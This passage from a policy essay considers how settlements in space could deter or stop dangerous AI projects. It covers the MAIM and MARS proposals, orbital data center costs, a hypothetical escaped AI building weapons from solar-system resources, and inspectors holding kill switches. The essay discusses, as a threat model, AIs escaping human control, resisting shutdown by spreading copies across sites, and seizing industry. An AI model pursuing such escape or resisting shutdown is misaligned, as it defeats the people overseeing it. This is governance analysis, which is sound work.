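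It is far from clear what an AI would count as a loss. It might value its hardware as a means to its goals. Even then, a threat to destroy that hardware gives the AI a reason to stop only if stopping would save it. If the AI expects people to shut it down either way, it loses nothing by carrying on. To deter it, people would have to offer it some form of survival and be able to keep that promise, which they may be very reluctant to do for a dangerous system.

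### Destroying the project or punishing its hosts

Suppose 50 people run a forbidden project in a Martian settlement of 10,000. An attacker could destroy their computers, which is denial, or breach the settlement's domes, which is punishment. Nearly everyone killed by breaching the domes would be someone who had no part in the project and may not have known about it.

A threat to the whole settlement could still work if the other residents can shut the project down, since it gives them a reason to do so. But the project's leaders may control the doors, the power and the news. If an AI has taken control, the residents are hostages with no influence over it, and killing them would achieve nothing. The threat would then be hard to believe, because the people making it would know this.

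A threat to strike only the computers is more credible, provided the habitats would survive. MAIM's rule about building data centers far from cities would help, but a small settlement may run its computers and life support on one power system. Hitting the reactor would then stop the project but also suffocate the residents. Separate power systems would fix this. At the average strength of Martian sunlight over a day, a 100-megawatt computer needs more than three square kilometres of solar panels. If those panels powered nothing else, an attacker could disable the computer by hitting them.

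The people running a rogue project would have good reason to use civilians as a shield. They could put the project's computers beneath a school and power both from the same reactor. Other settlements would need to inspect the layout before any crisis, and could treat a refusal to separate the computers from civilian facilities as a warning.

### Making AI harder to destroy

Under a rival proposal, Mutual AI Redundant Safeguards (MARS), each side would protect its AI infrastructure instead of leaving it vulnerable and threatening sabotage. The proposal assumes that states won't agree to regulate the race for superintelligence and that whoever comes second will never catch up, which tempts states to attack the leader's data centers. Each side would therefore harden its infrastructure and spread it across many places on Earth and eventually across planets. An attack would then take more resources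 and achieve less, so states would have less reason to launch one.

Copying a model to several sites would make it harder to destroy, and a few terabytes of weights are easy to copy. If there are copies at ten sites, an attacker with a 90 percent chance of destroying any one site has only a 35 percent chance of destroying them all, assuming the attempts are independent. But light delay would prevent computers on Earth and Mars from training one model together efficiently, because training requires chips to exchange results constantly. The extra sites would hold backups and run finished models, and a strike on the largest site could still interrupt a training run.

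MARS says that its protection might make a superintelligence more likely to get out of control, and it calls for ways to observe these systems. This risk is hard to avoid, because the ten sites that protect an AI from an enemy would also make it harder for people to switch off their own AI. If they had a 90 percent chance of shutting down each site, they too would fail to shut down all ten about two times in three.

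The Cold War argument for protecting weapons doesn't apply easily to AI projects either. Hidden submarines made both sides safer because they were useful mainly for retaliation, whereas a protected AI project might be building the means to disarm everyone else. Hendrycks and Khoja regard drastic hardening as an escalation that would confirm a rival's belligerent intentions. By Jervis's reasoning, MARS would calm or frighten a neighbour depending on what the neighbour believed the computers were for, and their purpose would be the hardest thing to judge from outside.

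### Data centers in orbit

The first large computers off Earth will probably be in low orbit, and companies have started to plan them. Google announced a satellite project in November 2025, and early in 2026 SpaceX applied to launch up to a million data center satellites. China has 12 computing satellites in orbit and has run a commercial AI model on them. Two studies from May 2026 disagree about whether computing in orbit makes economic sense.

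*Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, uses a public cost model that leaves out chips. Forethought includes $25.6 billion for chips and related hardware in every case, so the table's Forethought figures exclude that sum. All figures are for one gigawatt over five years.

| | Launch price per kilogram | On Earth | In orbit |
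|---|---|---|---|
| **NSDPI, main case** | $1,600 | $16.6 billion | $135.6 billion |
| **NSDPI, ambitious case with much better satellites** | $30 | $16.6 billion | $15.4 billion |
| **Forethought, conservative case** | $250 | $12.0 billion | $22.6 billion |
| **Forethought, median case** | $100 | $12.0 billion | $9.4 billion |

The two studies roughly agree about Earth. Much of their disagreement is about launch prices on Starship, SpaceX's large new rocket. NSDPI uses $1,600 per kilogram as the price once Starship is fully reusable, while Forethought gives about $1,500 as today's price and expects early full reuse to lower it to around $93. Forethought's reading fits the term "fully reusable" better, but SpaceX had not yet reused the upper stage when either study appeared. Launch prices explain only part of the difference, because NSDPI's main case would still cost $58.9 billion at $1 per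 kilogram.

Forethought thinks cooling computers in orbit is manageable. It calculates that light carbon-fibre radiators could shed 13 times as much heat per kilogram as those on the International Space Station, though nobody has flown them at the necessary scale. It thinks orbit is unlikely to hold a meaningful share of the world's computing power before 2030, but much of the computing power built during the 2030s could go there.

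The studies also disagree about what the computers would do. NSDPI expects them to train models first, because training can tolerate a slow connection to the ground. Forethought expects them to run finished models, because training needs very fast connections between chips, and links between satellites are far too slow. For a constellation of satellites, Forethought has the better argument, since the delay to the ground matters much less than the links between machines. A single large station would avoid the slow links, but nobody has assembled one. Orbital data centers would still be relevant to MAIM even if they only ran finished models, because a fleet of AIs doing research spends much of its time doing that, so part of an intelligence recursion could take place in orbit.

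A large station is a single target, and damage to one subsystem could disable all of it. A constellation would be much harder to shoot down. At the 27 kilowatts per satellite that NSDPI assumes, a one-gigawatt constellation would need about 37,000 satellites. Forethought estimates that an anti-satellite weapon costs tens of millions of dollars. At $20 million a shot, destroying the satellites individually would cost about $740 billion.

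A reckless attacker could instead spread debris throughout the orbit or set off a nuclear weapon there. Either would harm everyone's satellites, so the threat would be most credible from someone with few satellites to lose. Jamming or hacking the ground stations would be cheaper and easier to reverse.

Forethought concludes that AI in orbit would be harder to steal and easier to destroy than AI on the ground. No technicians work beside the machines, so a rival can't bribe one. This is good for security in general, but under MAIM, a government that can't steal a rival's model or send in a saboteur loses some of its mildest options for escalation and may turn to violent ones sooner.

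### Could an escaped AI build a decisive weapon in space?

Some people worry about a much larger version of the problem, in which a hostile AI escapes into space. Earth might have defensive AIs that obey companies, armies and governments, but those institutions may have no interest in settling space, or no authority to do it. The hostile AI could then use unclaimed material and sunlight to build machines that build more machines, and eventually make something that Earth couldn't stop. It might redirect an asteroid, or build a laser with a beam wider than the planet.

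If controlling more resources can bring decisive power, defenders have to control enough to defeat any weapon that somebody could build from the resources they leave unused. This requirement is very demanding because almost everything in the solar system is unused.

To double the sunlight that reaches Earth, the laser would need a beam of about $1.7\times10^{17}$ watts. Even if the laser wasted no power, solar panels near Earth's orbit that convert a fifth of the sunlight would have to cover 640 million square kilometres, more than Earth's surface. At 1.2 kilograms per square metre, Forethought's figure for a very light array, the panels would weigh around 760 billion tonnes, as much as nearly 600 asteroids a kilometre wide.

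A 1,000-tonne factory that kept doubling in size would reach the weapon's mass of about a trillion tonnes after 30 doublings. That would take 30 years if each doubling took a year, or two and a half years if each took a month. Nobody knows which is closer, because nobody has built a factory that can copy itself from raw rock. Either way, the project would have only 3 percent of its final mass five doublings before the end, so defenders who waited until it looked dangerous would act too late. The project could also threaten cities with a much smaller laser.

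The defenders have several replies:

- Earth begins with eight billion people and nearly all existing industry, while the AI would begin with whatever it could steal or launch. It would need mines, refineries and chip factories that work without people, and most of this technology doesn't exist yet.
- A huge, thin structure is easy to damage. A cheap projectile could break a mirror or a support that took years to build. This works better against the laser's optics than against its power supply, because a hole in a solar panel costs the AI only that part of the panel.
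- Construction on this scale would be hard to hide, since the panels have to face the Sun and give off heat. A project might pass for an asteroid mine in its early years, however, and those are the years when stopping it would be cheap.
- A more intelligent AI on Earth might defeat a rival with far more energy. Nobody can say how much intelligence makes up for how much power.

If these replies are right, Earth has the advantage early on, but that advantage shrinks with every doubling. They also favour finding and stopping the machines over deterring them. A threat to bomb Mars in 20 years would not deter an AI that expected to be invulnerable in ten. If people set up chip factories and self-copying industry throughout the solar system for their own purposes, as the MARS proposal would encourage, an escaped AI could seize them and skip most of the doublings.

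### Enforcement on the spot

A strike from another planet would arrive late, so some people would station enforcement where the danger is. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) argues for this at the scale of star systems and galaxies. If an aggressor took over a galaxy, its neighbours might need millions of years to find out and respond, and each would prefer to leave the fighting to someone else. Punishment would also be useless against an act that destroyed everyone.

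Forethought would therefore require every probe that leaves the solar system to carry a superintelligent guard that would stay more powerful than anyone in the new colony. It would watch large industry and any new superintelligence, prevent a few extreme harms, and stop further probes from leaving without a copy of the guard. The colonists would govern themselves in all other matters.

Forethought admits that its plan has serious drawbacks. A bad set of rules could become permanent. If all the guards shared one design, a flaw in it would affect every colony, but using many designs would raise the chance that at least one was faulty. Some people would consider the surveillance itself a loss of freedom. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only the narrow rules.

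Within the solar system, signals take minutes and journeys take months or years, so settlements could try a much more modest arrangement, in which inspectors from several settlements live beside each large data center, with sensors on its power supply and a switch that cuts the power. The inspectors could shut the center down within seconds, whereas a strike from Earth might take most of a year and could kill the people living nearby. The switch would have to be installed early. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* likewise advises building devices that bind an AI while people can still halt it.

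Inspectors from Mars who control an off switch for a computer on Ceres could abuse it in an unrelated dispute, especially if the computer runs the air supply. Requiring inspectors from three settlements to agree would make abuse harder but would let one corrupt inspector block a shutdown. Inspectors also couldn't switch off an AI on a hidden asteroid, because they can guard only the sites they know about.

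The threat of bombardment could help enforce such an arrangement. Other settlements could threaten to destroy a data center's power supply if its owners expelled the inspectors or disabled their switch. Those acts would be a much clearer red line than a level of AI capability, because everyone would know at once when somebody had crossed it. This approach would also partly avoid Abecassis's circle, provided the settlements agreed to inspection before any of them had a dangerous project to hide. The weapons would still have to be close enough to arrive before the project finished.
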